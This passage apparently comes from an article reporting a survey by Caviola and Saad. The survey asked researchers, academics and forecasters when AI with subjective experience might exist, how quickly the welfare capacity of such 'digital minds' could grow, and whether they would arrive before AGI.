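The answers varied with expertise. For 2040, the median was about 50 per cent among both the digital minds researchers and the AI experts, 35 per cent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion, but Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They also cite a larger survey in which AI researchers and the American public both gave a median date of 2050 for a 50 per cent chance that AI with subjective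 experience would exist.

Participants expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Assuming that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, they estimated how long digital minds would take to collectively match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion, though some expected it to take centuries or never happen. Going from a thousand to a trillion in nine years would require about 30 doublings, or more than three a year. But participants pointed out that owners could run many digital minds on computers they already had, so the first few doublings might need little new hardware. Welfare capacity could also rise without any increase in output if individual minds became capable of more happiness or suffering.

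Whether digital minds arrive before or after AGI could matter more than how fast events unfold. Participants were also asked, "What's the likelihood that the first digital minds are created before creating AGI?", with AGI defined as AI that at least matches humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median answer was 27.5 per cent, partly because some participants doubted that digital minds would ever exist. One reason given for expecting AGI first was that valuable work does not require subjective experience. If AGI did come first, the first digital minds would enter an economy where machines could already do nearly all the work, so their owners would need some other reason to put them to work.
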